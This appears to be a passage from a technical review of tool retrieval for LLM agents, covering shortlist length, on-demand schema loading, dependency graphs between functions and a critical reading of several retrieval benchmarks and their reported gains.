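Repantis and colleagues also tested whether shorter lists help the model choose. They trained new versions of the program that stopped earlier, and required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick exactly one function for each of 120 BFCL requests. The last column of the table applies their formula to their results.

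| Functions shown | Availability | Selection | Success | Bits over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| 2.2 on average, set by the program | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

Claude picked the correct function more often from the program's short lists, 93.1 against 87.1 percent, but the fixed five still had two more successes overall, so the two methods were about equal. Ranking the three methods by bits reverses their order by success, so a developer who chose a length by maximising bits would have chosen the least successful of the three. The measure is useful for checking that a retriever does better than luck, but it has no specific penalty for leaving out the correct function.

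The 6-point gap in selection also overstates how much a few extra functions distract Claude, because the two percentages cover different requests, and the fixed list included the correct function for more of the difficult ones. For the 78 requests where BM25 ranked the correct function first, both methods always included it, and Claude succeeded on about 75 with the program's lists and 74 with the fixed five. For the 23 requests where the correct function ranked second to fifth, Claude selected it 77 percent of the time when the program's list included it, compared with 61 percent with the fixed five, which always included it. But the program's lists included it for only 62 percent of these requests, so Claude's overall success with them was about 48 percent.

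The best length for a shortlist depends more on the retriever than on any general rule. On MetaTool, the same training produced lists of about two functions with embeddings but 81 out of 100 candidates with BM25, because BM25's scores were a poor guide to where to stop. In Gillespie and Perry's catalogue, F1 levelled off at about ten functions, and they could not detect any difference between 20 and 50. Over that range, longer lists probably gained as much by including the needed functions more often as they lost by making selection harder. If so, the shortest list is best because it uses the fewest tokens.

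Ten functions is therefore a reasonable starting point for a single-function request with a decent embedding retriever. The developer can then measure availability and selection on real requests and lengthen the list as long as the product of the two keeps rising. That product will probably stop rising sooner for a small model. Chen and colleagues' 3B model lost over 16 points between 10 and 50 functions, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed over the same range.

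### Loading schemas on demand

In the systems above, the harness builds the shortlist before the model begins. The large providers now also let the model retrieve schemas while it works. The developer adds a search tool and marks functions for deferred loading, which keeps their full schemas out of the prompt. Google is the most recent provider to offer this. *Introducing Tool Retrieval in the Gemini API* (Loher and Kassner, 2026) announced a preview on 19 November 2026. The three providers' systems use similar settings but differ in what information the model receives before it searches.

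| Provider | What the model first sees of a deferred function | How it gets the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Name and description | Asks for the function by name |
| OpenAI | Name and description, or only those of the group or server it belongs to | Searches for functions or whole groups |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Searches by text pattern or keywords |

With Google's system, the model still chooses from the complete list of names and descriptions, as Newsroom America's *Google Adds Tool Retrieval to Gemini API to Cut Token Costs* (2026) explains. The system leaves out only the parameters until the model requests them. Every function therefore remains available, but the model still has to tell similar descriptions apart. The token saving is also limited because the names and descriptions stay in the prompt, and they make up about a third of the text in the weather schema from the first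 section.

OpenAI's *Tool search* works the same way for individual functions. It saves more if the developer puts functions into named groups, because the model sees only each group's name and description until it opens that group. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group. Clear group descriptions matter more in this arrangement, since the model must choose which group to open from the names and descriptions alone.

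Anthropic's version hides deferred functions from the model, so a poor search can leave it without the function it needs. The model writes either a regular expression (a pattern that text must match) or a plain-language query that BM25 compares with the functions' names, descriptions and arguments. According to Anthropic, a search returns up to five functions by default, and a request can include up to 10,000 deferred ones. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most used functions always loaded and to tell the model which categories it can search. Developers who find keyword search too weak can supply their own search method, such as one based on embeddings.

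All three providers add newly loaded schemas late in the conversation instead of at the start of the prompt. The start therefore stays the same between requests, and prompt caching keeps working. A harness that puts a different shortlist at the top of every prompt loses the benefit of caching.

Anthropic reports that tool search typically cuts the tokens used for tool definitions by more than 85 percent. *Advanced tool use* reports that in the company's internal tests, tool search raised accuracy from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5. The stronger model gained less, and both are now old. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that Claude gets worse at picking tools beyond 30 to 50 functions. Xu and colleagues' results don't match that threshold, since recent Anthropic models barely got worse with 128 functions, but it may hold for older models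 or for catalogues with vaguer descriptions.

Gillespie and Perry independently tested OpenAI's version. With all 584 functions, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 50.3 percent with tool search, compared with 42.1 percent without it and 52.5 percent with an embedding shortlist. With only 51 functions, tool search lowered F1 by 6.3 points, because choosing a group first added a step that could go wrong. Deferred loading is therefore a poor default for short lists. Anthropic's kit for building agents has an automatic setting that compares the size of the deferrable definitions with 10 percent of the context window. In a 200,000-token window, that is about 100 functions of 200 tokens each.

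### Required functions that the request doesn't mention

A better retriever or a longer list helps when the correct function ranks just below the cut-off, but helps much less when a required function is unrelated to the wording of the request. In the email example, nothing in the request would lead a retriever to rank Login or Validate above hundreds of other functions. If their scores were no better than random, a shortlist of 20 from a catalogue of 500 would include Login 4 percent of the time and both functions about 0.15 percent of the time.

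TinyAgent's classifier overcame this problem with tens of thousands of examples for 16 functions, but few developers could produce enough examples for a catalogue of 500. An option that takes less work is to have the model break the request into steps and search for each one. Lu and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 31.3 to 36.4 percent with a library of 100 functions. But the model has to think of logging in as a step before reading any schema that mentions it.

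A model that can search for tools while it works can still find a function missing from its shortlist. It might call UpdateEmail, receive an error saying that the user is not signed in, and then search for a login function. This approach involves a failed call and depends on a clear error message, and some functions may do something unwanted before they fail.

The missing information is often in the catalogue. For example, UpdateEmail's schema might require a session token, and Login's might list one as its output. Comparing the request with each description separately cannot reveal that connection, but a link between the two functions can record it.

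## What a link between two functions can mean

A link between UpdateEmail and Login could mean that users must sign in before they can change their address. It could also mean that people often call both functions in one session, or that both belong to the same server. Names such as "tool graph" and "relevance graph" are used for networks of any of these links, but a harness can't use every kind of link in the same way. If UpdateEmail needs Login, the harness should add Login to the shortlist. If a link means that two functions do the same job, the harness should usually show only one of them.

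To try each relation on the toy catalogue, we assume that an accounts server provides Validate, Login and UpdateEmail, and a mail server provides SendEmail and SearchEmail. Validate returns true or false, Login returns a session token that UpdateEmail requires, and SearchEmail returns messages with their senders' addresses.

| Relation | What the link records | Example | What a harness can do with it |
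|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | One function needs another's output or prior success | UpdateEmail needs Login | Add Login whenever it shows UpdateEmail |
| Type compatibility | An output could fill an input | SearchEmail returns addresses and SendEmail takes one | Check the pair for a dependency |
| Transition | One function has followed another in recorded use | SendEmail often follows SearchEmail | Rank SendEmail higher after a search |
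| Joint use | The same task has used both | Validate and UpdateEmail | Retrieve both for similar tasks |
| Membership | Both belong to one server or category | SendEmail and SearchEmail | Open or close the whole group |
| Similarity | The descriptions mean much the same | SendEmail and another server's gmail_send | Merge them or drop one |

### One relation without another

Gao and colleagues define a function as dependent on another if it needs the other's result as an input or needs the other for prior verification. Login, for example, depends on Validate for verification, although nothing Validate returns fits Login's inputs, which are a username and a password. A program that only compared outputs with inputs would miss this link.

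SearchEmail and UpdateEmail are compatible, but neither depends on the other. A sender's address from SearchEmail would fit UpdateEmail's parameter for the new address, but changing an address doesn't require a mailbox search. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) describe a similar case in *In-N-Out*, a dataset of links between outputs and inputs. ResetPassword needs the user's own email address, and SearchFriends returns email addresses, but it would make no sense to connect the two. Such functions are also harmful distractors, since Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* that irrelevant functions with compatible types severely lowered models' success rates.

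Logs may show SendEmail following SearchEmail because people look up a message and then reply, but sending doesn't require a search. Validate and UpdateEmail appear in the same task, but not one directly after the other, because Login comes between them. Functions can also be used together in no particular order. *Towards Completeness-Oriented Tool Retrieval for Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for the value of some gold and some Amazon shares in Chinese yuan. The model needs a gold price, a share price and an exchange rate, and it can look up the two prices in either order.

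Similar functions are often not the ones a task needs together. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) points out that once a shortlist has one flight function, a second adds almost nothing. A retriever that scores each function separately might therefore return several share-price functions and leave out the exchange-rate function the task also needs.

Similar functions can also be on different servers, as the 18 Gmail tools from the first section are. One server can hold functions that do quite different things, so sharing a server is a poor guide to similarity.

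### Using a link safely

The direction of a dependency link matters. A harness that reversed the link from UpdateEmail to Login would offer to change the user's email address after every login. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), a search that followed dependency links only forwards found fewer dependent pairs than a search with no graph.

Some dependencies apply only to certain requests. Lumer, Basavaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Graph RAG-Tool Fusion*, distinguish four kinds, according to whether a whole function or one parameter has the dependency, and whether it is direct or indirect:

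- A function may need another to work at all, as when it needs one that turns on the Wi-Fi.
- A function may merely benefit from another, as a restaurant booking may benefit from a weather forecast.
- A parameter may have to come from another function, as a product ID does.
- A parameter may need another function only for some wordings. "Tomorrow" requires today's date, but 25 December 2025 does not.

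A harness that treated all four as strict requirements would add many functions that the request doesn't need.

A dependency can also justify hiding a function temporarily. Babu and Iyer note that a function can be relevant but premature, and *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a filter that shows the model only the functions needed for the next step. Under that filter, UpdateEmail would stay hidden until Login had succeeded. Hiding functions requires more reliable links than adding them, because a false link that adds a function gives the model one more distractor, while a false link that hides one may make the task impossible.

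Linking functions by group membership carries a similar risk. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025) describes an agent framework that lets developers bundle functions into groups, such as "browser tools", and activate a group only when the agent needs it. This is simple and saves many tokens, but a function in an active group may depend on one in an inactive group. In AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps that Lee and colleagues studied, 76 percent of the links between functions connect different apps, although only 30 percent of the tasks involve more than one app.

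### Links written by hand or read from schemas

People can judge links well, but they don't have time to judge many. In *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, Kolluru and Sportsman (2026) worked with skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when needed. Choosing among skills poses much the same problem as choosing among functions. An earlier attempt to link the skills in their library by hand stalled after 16 of 134. In the current library of about 690, only one skill lists related skills.

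Lee and colleagues got much further by filtering the pairs first. AppWorld's 457 functions gave 1,916,351 possible pairs of an output and an input. Filters based on data types, embeddings and a language model's ratings left 48,757 pairs, and two experienced developers judged them all. They disagreed on 19 percent and settled these by discussion. They accepted 32,854 links, or 1.7 percent of all possible pairs. Just over half of these links hold only in some cases, such as when a note contains an email address.

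The filters may have removed many real links. Lee and colleagues inspected 100 discarded pairs and found none that a developer would use, but with a sample that small, nearly 3 percent of all discarded pairs could still be real links. That would be more than 50,000 links, which is more than the developers accepted.

Even a correct link of this kind shows only that one function could supply another's input. The average AppWorld function has 32 possible suppliers, so a harness that added all of them to a shortlist would make it long again.

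Reading links from schemas takes little work but is often impossible, because MCP doesn't require a server to describe its outputs. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) ran the Graph-of-Skills program on 257 functions from 28 MCP servers. None of the functions had an output schema, so the part of the program that matches outputs to inputs found no links, and a language model then added 254.

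Even where output schemas exist, types alone are a weak guide to whether two functions are linked, because a text output fits almost any text input, whether it holds a city, a password or an email address.

### Links from a language model or from logs

Kolluru and Sportsman used an inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the links. For each skill, the program found up to eight others with the most similar embeddings and prompted the model to identify which of eight relations, such as "requires" or "precedes", held between them. This produced 1,421 links in about 15 minutes for $2.70. The program also deleted 113 links that would have created circles, such as two skills that each had to come before the other.

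Kolluru and Sportsman then audited 48 of the links. They judged 29 correct (60 percent), 12 plausible and 7 wrong. Many of the mistakes were about direction, and links such as "precedes" did worse than links such as "complements", which mean the same both ways. All six "requires" links were correct or plausible. This is encouraging because direction matters just as much for them, but six is a very small sample.

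A more basic problem is that the program gave the model only pairs that were already similar. Of the 1,022 distinct pairs the model linked, 98.6 percent also had a similarity link. In the email example, the program could connect UpdateEmail to Login only if one was among the other's eight nearest neighbours, which is unlikely in a catalogue full of email functions. Choosing candidates by similarity therefore tends to exclude the links that a similarity-based retriever misses.

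Language models also often fail to recognise dependencies between functions in different apps. Lee and colleagues report that models identified the functions needed to supply an input about 80 percent of the time when these were in the same app, but only 6 percent of the time in AppWorld when they were in another app. Models did much better after training on the developers' links, even with functions that weren't in the training data.

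Kolluru and Sportsman originally planned to learn links from logs, reasoning that people use related skills together. But the organisation had no central record of the order in which people used skills, and a new skill has no history. Logs also don't show whether people use two functions in sequence out of habit or because one needs the other. If everyone checks the weather before booking a restaurant, the log looks the same as if the booking function required a forecast.

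### A classifier trained on pairs

Gao and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call a discriminator, to read two descriptions and predict whether the first function depends on the second, the second on the first, or neither. Their training data, TDI300K, has two parts. They built the larger part from a public collection of real code:

1. GPT-3.5 wrote a description of a function from its code.
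2. It invented a second function that would either use the first one's output or supply its input.
3. It checked whether the two really had this dependency, and the researchers discarded the pairs that failed.

Swapping the functions in a pair gave examples of the opposite direction, and shuffling the pairs gave examples of unrelated functions. Each of the three answers has 92,000 examples. The smaller part has 35,450 hand-labelled pairs of real functions, and only 6 percent of them have a dependency.

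The instructions to GPT-3.5 cover only the half of the definition about whether one function's input comes from another's output, and omit prior verification. A pair like Login and Validate would probably fail this check, so the classifier could learn about such pairs only from the 2,085 dependent pairs in the hand-labelled part of the data.

The test used 120 dependent and 500 unrelated pairs from API-Bank. The classifier had a precision of 0.893 and a recall of 0.760. Taken at face value, these figures mean it found about 91 of the 120 dependencies and predicted about 11 that did not exist.

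Precision would be lower in most real catalogues, where dependencies are rarer and the classifier has more unrelated pairs to misclassify. On the hand-labelled validation pairs, precision was only 0.775.

Checking every pair also becomes expensive. A catalogue of N functions has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the cost grows roughly with the square of N. The table below assumes that each pair costs a sixth of a cent to check, about what Kolluru and Sportsman paid for each similar pair, and that the checker wrongly links one in 1,000 unrelated pairs.

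| | 100 functions | 10,000 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to check | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| Cost with a language model | $8 | $83,000 |
| False links | 5 | 50,000 |
| False links per function | 0.1 | 10 |

A small classifier would take far less compute to run, but it would still produce false links. With 10,000 functions, wrongly linking just 0.1% of pairs gives each function about ten false links, which could easily outnumber its real ones.

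For ToolBench, Gao and colleagues compared only functions in the same category, which avoids most comparisons but misses any link between categories. Recording what each function requires and what it changes, as Babu and Iyer do in their benchmark, also avoids comparing functions pair by pair. A catalogue of 10,000 functions then needs 10,000 records, which ordinary software can match. Babu and Iyer mention a project, Contract2Tool, that tries to learn such records from schemas, documentation and logs.

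Better links improve retrieval. Gao and colleagues got better results with a hand-made graph than with the predicted one. But a link can help retrieval even if it names the wrong relation. In one of their examples, a football function called Get Next Predictions is marked as depending on Get Today's Predictions. The reason for this dependency is unclear, but the request needed both functions, so the link brought in the missing one. The two functions are probably just used together. A harness that used this link to order calls would delay one of them unnecessarily.

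### COLT: learning which functions work together

COLT, the retriever that Qu and colleagues developed, learns from past requests which functions are used together. It links functions indirectly, through "scenes". A scene is the complete set of correct functions for one request. The scene for a request about a trip to Paris, for example, might contain functions for transport, weather, hotels and sights.

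Training has two stages. The first trains an ordinary embedding model to match requests with functions. The second builds three graphs, which link requests to scenes, requests to functions, and scenes to functions. It then repeatedly updates each embedding from those of its neighbours. In the graph of requests and scenes, for example, the update for a request q is:

new embedding of q = sum over its scenes s of (embedding of s) ÷ √(n_q × n_s)

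Here n_q is the number of scenes linked to the request, and n_s is the number of requests linked to the scene. The division keeps heavily connected scenes from dominating. Further training aligns the embeddings from the different graphs and rewards the model for ranking all the correct functions highly, not just the most obvious one.

On part of ToolBench, the second stage raised the share of requests for which every required function ranked in the top five from 48.3 to 70.1 percent. On ToolLens, Qu and colleagues' own dataset, it raised the share with every required function in the top three from 59.5 to 84.6 percent. But ToolLens leaves out authentication functions, so it can't show whether COLT would find Login for a request that mentions only an email address.

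Zhang's AppWorld test counts login functions as required. After training on 90 requests, COLT included every required function in its shortlist of 16 for 32.8 percent of the test requests. Most of the functions it missed ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer shortlist would include some of them.

Other researchers disagree about how much the graphs contribute. *MassTool* (2025) found COLT to be the best existing method it compared, but *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that COLT's graph stage made results worse than the first stage alone. The benefit probably depends on the training data, because COLT needs past requests with known answers, and a newly added function has none.

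### ToolScope: merging functions that do the same job

Similarity links can shrink the catalogue itself. Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *ToolScope*, a paper presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 and unrelated to an open-source project of the same name, merge overlapping functions in four steps:

1. Find pairs of functions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.82.
2. Ask GPT-4o whether each pair does essentially the same job, and link the pairs that do.
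3. Treat every set of connected functions as one group, and have GPT-4o check the group and split it if necessary.
4. Keep the shortest name in each group and write one schema that covers all of its functions.

The check in step 3 matters because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C do different jobs. In BFCL, GPT-4o approved a group of five functions that calculate the area of a triangle. It split another group because two of the functions calculated speed under any constant acceleration, while the third applied only to free fall.

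Merging removed 14 percent of the functions in BFCL, 25 percent in the UltraTool benchmark and 2 percent in the Seal-Tools benchmark. On BFCL, GPT-4o's accuracy with a shortlist of five rose from 88.8 to 93.8 percent. Some of that gain probably comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues updated the answer key to match the merged functions, but scored the original catalogue with the old key, under which an equally good duplicate counts as wrong. A fairer comparison would accept any of the duplicates when scoring the original catalogue.

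On Seal-Tools, merging raised accuracy from 69.4 to 91.8 percent, a surprisingly large gain from removing 2 percent of the functions. But a reranker, a second model that rescores the retrieved functions, reached 91.2 percent without merging. Using both gave 93.1 percent, so merging added only about 2 points to the reranker's accuracy.

ToolScope writes a new schema for each group but no code to run it. A working system would need a program that chooses one of the original functions and turns each call to the merged function into a call to that one. The choice hardly matters for triangle areas, but it does for the 18 Gmail tools, because Tang and colleagues found that tools for the same job often differ in security warnings and in how well their developers maintain them. The tool with the shortest name isn't necessarily the safest.

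## Narrowing the list by following dependencies

A link between UpdateEmail and Login lets a retriever add Login to the shortlist even though the request doesn't mention it. The retriever can mix each function's embedding with those of its neighbours before any request arrives, or it can find UpdateEmail first and then follow its links to the functions it depends on. In *Bidirectional Semantic Complementary Tool Retrieval for Remote Sensing Agents*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call the first approach implicit feature aggregation and the second explicit topological traversal.

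### Blending: Tool Graph Retriever

Tool Graph Retriever, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, works in three steps:

1. A classifier predicts which functions depend on which, and these predictions become the links of a graph.
2. A fixed formula replaces each function's embedding with a mixture of its own embedding and those of its neighbours.
3. When a request arrives, the retriever compares the request's embedding with the mixtures and returns the closest functions.

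Only the last step happens at the time of the request, so a search takes no longer than it would with ordinary embeddings. The formula in step 2 is:

new X = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) X

X is a table with one row per function, which holds that function's embedding. A is a grid with a 1 for every pair of functions that share a link and a 0 for every other pair. I links each function to itself, so that it keeps part of its own embedding. D holds each function's degree, which is its number of links, including the one to itself. For a single function i with degree d_i, the formula comes to:

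new embedding of i = sum over i and its neighbours j of (embedding of j) ÷ √(d_i × d_j)

COLT uses the same kind of sum, but it goes on to train the embeddings, whereas this formula has nothing to train.

Suppose a retriever gives the five functions in the email example the invented similarity scores in the table below. Two-way links connect UpdateEmail to Login and Login to Validate. Blending the scores instead of the embeddings keeps the arithmetic short. Login's new score, for example, is 0.1 ÷ 3 + 0.8 ÷ √6 + 0.05 ÷ √6 = 0.38.

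| Function | Original score | Degree | Blended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpdateEmail | 0.80 | 2 | 0.44 |
| SendEmail | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| SearchEmail | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Login | 0.10 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Validate | 0.05 | 2 | 0.07 |

The top three functions by original score are UpdateEmail, SendEmail and SearchEmail. By blended score, they are SendEmail, UpdateEmail and Login. Login makes the shortlist because the formula gives it a share of UpdateEmail's high score. Validate does not, because it is two links away from UpdateEmail and the formula passes scores along only one link, so the agent still lacks a function it needs.

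Repeating the formula doesn't solve this. A second round raises Validate's score to 0.19, still below SearchEmail's, and further rounds never raise it above 0.28. By the fifth round, UpdateEmail itself has fallen below SearchEmail.

SendEmail, a distractor, now comes first because it has no neighbours and keeps its whole score, while UpdateEmail keeps only half of its own and gains little from Login. This ranking comes from blending the scores, which is exact only for a retriever that compares embeddings by their dot product. Gao and colleagues got their best results with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. If all the embeddings had the same length and the three linked functions had nothing in common, the cosine scores after blending would be 0.68 for UpdateEmail, 0.57 for Login and 0.10 for Validate. UpdateEmail would be first again, and Validate would still miss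 the shortlist.

The method works only if it uses each link in both directions. Gao and colleagues draw each link from the dependent function to its prerequisite. If the formula used only that direction, UpdateEmail's embedding would absorb part of Login's, but Login's would absorb nothing from UpdateEmail's, and Login would stay near the bottom of the ranking.

Another problem arises when many functions depend on Login, because its embedding then blends with all of theirs. If 100 functions depended on Login and 99 of them scored zero for this request, Login's blended score would be about 0.06 instead of 0.38.

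### Walking: Graph RAG-Tool Fusion

Lumer and colleagues leave the embeddings alone and use the graph after the search. Their method, Graph RAG-Tool Fusion, builds the shortlist as follows:

1. A search finds the k functions most similar to the request. The tests used k = 3.
2. A language model can then rerank these functions by relevance, though this step is optional.
3. The program puts the top function on the list and follows its dependency links depth-first. That means it goes to one prerequisite, and then to that function's own prerequisites, before it comes back for the next one. It skips functions already on the list and stops at a set number per starting function.
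4. It does the same for each of the other starting functions.
5. It cuts the finished list to a maximum length, K.

In the email example, the search returns UpdateEmail, SendEmail and SearchEmail. The program adds UpdateEmail, then Login, then Validate, then SendEmail. If K is 3, the shortlist contains exactly the three functions the request needs. Login and Validate are included no matter how low they scored or how many other functions depend on Login.

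The walk depends heavily on the search. If SendEmail had ranked first, the list would begin with SendEmail, UpdateEmail and Login, and the cut would remove Validate. If UpdateEmail had not been among the three starting functions, the walk would have found none of the required ones. Wang and colleagues criticize walking in general for this dependence and prefer blending. But blending has a milder form of the same weakness, because Login gets a high score from UpdateEmail only if UpdateEmail has one. If UpdateEmail's original score were 0.2, Login's blended score would be 0.14.

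### How much blending helps

Gao and colleagues measured how often the top ten results included every required function. They tested a small general-purpose embedding model and one trained on ToolBench. The ToolBench requests came from its I1 level, where each request stays within one category.

| Benchmark | Embedding model | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | General | 59.2% | 69.8% |
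| API-Bank | Trained on ToolBench | 62.4% | 78.8% |
| ToolBench-I1 | General | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| ToolBench-I1 | Trained on ToolBench | 69.0% | 73.0% |

With the stronger model, the predicted graph produced a solid gain on API-Bank, raising the number of requests with complete shortlists from 194 to 245 out of 311. A hand-made graph raised it to 254, or 81.7 percent.

The corresponding gain on ToolBench is much less certain. Its published completeness rates are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 requests, so the difference between 69 and 73 percent may be only four requests. The general model improved by 20 points there, perhaps because it had missed many functions that the graph could then add.

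Blending can also lower the rank of the function the user asked for. In one API-Bank request, a user gives a username and password and asks to delete an account, which requires GetUserToken and DeleteAccount. Without the graph, DeleteAccount ranked first and GetUserToken wasn't in the top five. With the graph, GetUserToken ranked first and DeleteAccount fell to fifth, with Transfer, OpenBankAccount and RegisterUser between them. The top five now included both required functions, but a shortlist of four would have left out DeleteAccount. The three unneeded functions may have risen because they are also linked to GetUserToken.

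*LIBRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an adapted version of Tool Graph Retriever, in which a language model predicted the links, with its own method, also called LIBRA, and with the same embeddings without a graph. The table shows the percentage of required functions that each method shortlisted.

| Benchmark | Length of shortlist | Embeddings alone | Tool Graph Retriever, adapted | LIBRA |
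|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 15 | 28.7 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| SciToolEval (scientific computing) | 10 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 15 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 86.4 |

Blending helped on AppWorld, made no real difference on BFCL and hurt results on SciToolEval. The number of functions each request needs probably explains part of the difference. An AppWorld task needs 8.2 functions on average, compared with only about 1.3 for SciToolEval, as implied by its published precision and recall. With so few functions needed, demoting the main one to make room for its neighbours is likely to do more harm than good. The language model may also have predicted worse links than Gao and colleagues' trained classifier would have.

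LIBRA avoids the demotion by never lowering a score. It goes one link back from each function that the search found, and gives each prerequisite the average of its own score and the scores of the functions that need it, unless that average is lower than its own score. In the email example, Login rises to (0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.45, while UpdateEmail keeps its 0.8 and SendEmail its 0.5. The top three are then UpdateEmail, SendEmail and Login. Validate is again too far away to be reached.

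Better links may account for some of LIBRA's lead. Its program runs pairs of functions in a test environment and, for most links, checks that the second function fails without the first. These links can connect functions that are far apart in a similarity ranking. For one AppWorld request, the function that changes a phone alarm ranked first and the phone's login function ranked 28th. For a SciToolEval request, the main function ranked first and a required format converter ranked 169th, too low for a shortlist of reasonable length to include it by similarity alone.

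These tests measure only what is on the shortlist, and not whether a model then completes the task.

### How far the design of ToolLinkOS explains its results

Lumer and colleagues report much larger gains from walking, of 71.7 points on their own benchmark, ToolLinkOS, and 22.1 points on ToolSandbox. They measure mean average precision over the top ten results, which is higher when the required functions appear early in the list. To score a list, they take the position of each required function and calculate the share of functions up to and including that position that are required. They then average these shares over all the required functions, counting a missing one as zero. In the email example, a list of UpdateEmail, SendEmail and SearchEmail scores 1/3, while UpdateEmail, Login and Validate scores 1.

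| Benchmark and measure | Embeddings alone | Walk | Walk with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLinkOS, average precision, top 10 | 21.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| ToolSandbox, average precision, top 10 | 44.0 | 52.1 | 66.1 |
| ToolSandbox, recall, top 10 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| ToolSandbox, recall, top 20 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, recall, top 30 | 96.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The headline gains compare the walk with reranking to embeddings without reranking, so they include any effect of GPT-4o reordering the starting functions. Without reranking, the gains are 64.6 and 8.1 points.

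On ToolSandbox, the walk improved the order of the list more than its contents. Without reranking, it found fewer of the required functions in the top ten than embeddings did. Its recall also stopped rising at 83.3 percent, probably because the walk ran out of links to follow before it had listed 20 functions. Embeddings reached 96.2 percent with a list of 30, but that is nearly the whole catalogue of 33.

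ToolLinkOS has 573 fictional functions that can't run. Lumer and colleagues made them with the help of language models and checked that each had 3 to 10 dependencies (6.3 on average). GPT-4o then wrote the requests and the answer key from the functions' descriptions and dependency lists. Its instructions were to leave dependencies out of the request unless they were part of what the user wanted, and to include the necessary ones in the answer key. The walk follows the same dependency lists, so it has access to most of the answer key.

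In one example from those instructions, a user asks to download *The Great Gatsby* from Audible. The answer key requires five functions: one that downloads the book, one that logs in, one that checks that the email address is valid, and two that check the Wi-Fi and mobile connections. Nothing in the request suggests the last three, and few real agents would have to call a function to check the Wi-Fi before each download.

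This design makes a low score for embeddings almost inevitable. With an average of 6.3 dependencies, a request might need 7.3 functions. A retriever that ranked the main function first and found none of the others would have an average precision of 1 ÷ 7.3, or 14 percent. Lumer and colleagues measured 21.0 percent, which is not much higher. Most of the 64.6-point gain therefore probably comes from how they built the benchmark. The result shows that the walk works when the links are complete and correct, but it is little evidence about catalogues with fewer links or with predicted ones.

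ToolSandbox is a better guide because its developers didn't design it around this method and its functions have only 1.6 dependencies each, but Lumer and colleagues still prepared the graph themselves. AppWorld may be the fairest of these tests, because its tasks and required functions existed before Li and colleagues made their graph. LIBRA's one-link walk raised recall on AppWorld by 12 points.

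### The graph-tool-call test

A developer's test of a small model is a more extreme example of a gain that seems to come from a graph. In *I gave an LLM 248 tools and accuracy dropped to 12%*, Son tested Qwen3 4B with 248 functions for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. The model was right 12 percent of the time with all 248 functions in the prompt, and 82 percent of the time with five functions chosen by Son's open-source library, graph-tool-call. Son wrote that graph-based retrieval had fixed the problem, while vector search, which retrieves by embeddings, had not.

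The project's own records support the numbers but not the explanation. The results on its package page, graph-tool-call's *Graph-structured tool retrieval for LLM agents*, are more detailed:

| Functions in the prompt | Correct function in the top five | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 248 | – | 12% | 8,192 |
| Five, from BM25 and the graph | 91% | 78% | 1,613 |
| Five, with embeddings added | 94% | 80% | 1,728 |
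| Five, with model-written keywords added | 96% | 82% | 1,699 |
| Five, with both added | 98% | 82% | 1,924 |

Reaching 82 percent required extra keywords and example requests that a language model had written for each function. Without them, keyword search and the graph reached 78 percent. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 2 percent, so the test probably used 50 requests, and the difference between 78 and 82 percent would be two requests. More importantly, the table has no row for BM25 or embeddings without the graph, so we can't tell how much the graph contributed.

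The 12 percent is also doubtful as a measure of how well the model chooses from 248 functions. The prompt came to exactly 8,192 tokens, a common setting for the size of a context window. Five of these functions took 1,613 tokens, or about 320 each, so all 248 would need around 80,000. The software that ran the model probably cut off the rest. Only about 25 functions fit into 8,192 tokens, which is 10 percent of the catalogue and close to the model's 12 percent accuracy. A later version of the graph-tool-call page gives "context overflow" as the cause.

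The shortlist was less accurate than the full list when the full list was short enough to fit. With 19, 38 and 50 functions, the same model was right 100, 96.7 and 100 percent of the time when given the full list, and 95, 90 and 87.5 percent of the time when given a shortlist of five. The shortlist used 64 to 88 percent fewer tokens.

Son later ran the missing comparison in *I Built a Graph-Based Tool Search Engine for LLM Agents*, testing search with and without the graph on nine catalogues of 19 to 1,068 functions. BM25 put the correct functions in the top five 91.6 percent of the time and embeddings did so 96.8 percent of the time, and adding the graph changed neither figure. With all 1,068 functions of GitHub's interface, embeddings scored 88 percent and BM25 with the graph scored 78 percent. Son called the results humbling and concluded that a graph can't compete with embeddings at ranking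 individual functions.

The exact tie probably comes from how the library now ranks functions. In an earlier version, the graph helped determine the ranking and made some results worse. Son changed the program so that functions from the graph rank below every result from the main search. If that search returns five functions, the graph can't change the top five. The comparison also wasn't a good test of prerequisites, since each missed request that Son lists needed only one function.

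Son now presents the graph as a way to find whole chains of calls, such as looking up an order before refunding it. In a recent description of graph-tool-call, the main result is that following links raised the share of required input-supplying functions that appeared on the list from 14.3 to 100 percent. The test used seven hand-picked shopping cases, and the project describes it as a check on the software, not an estimate of how accurately models call functions.

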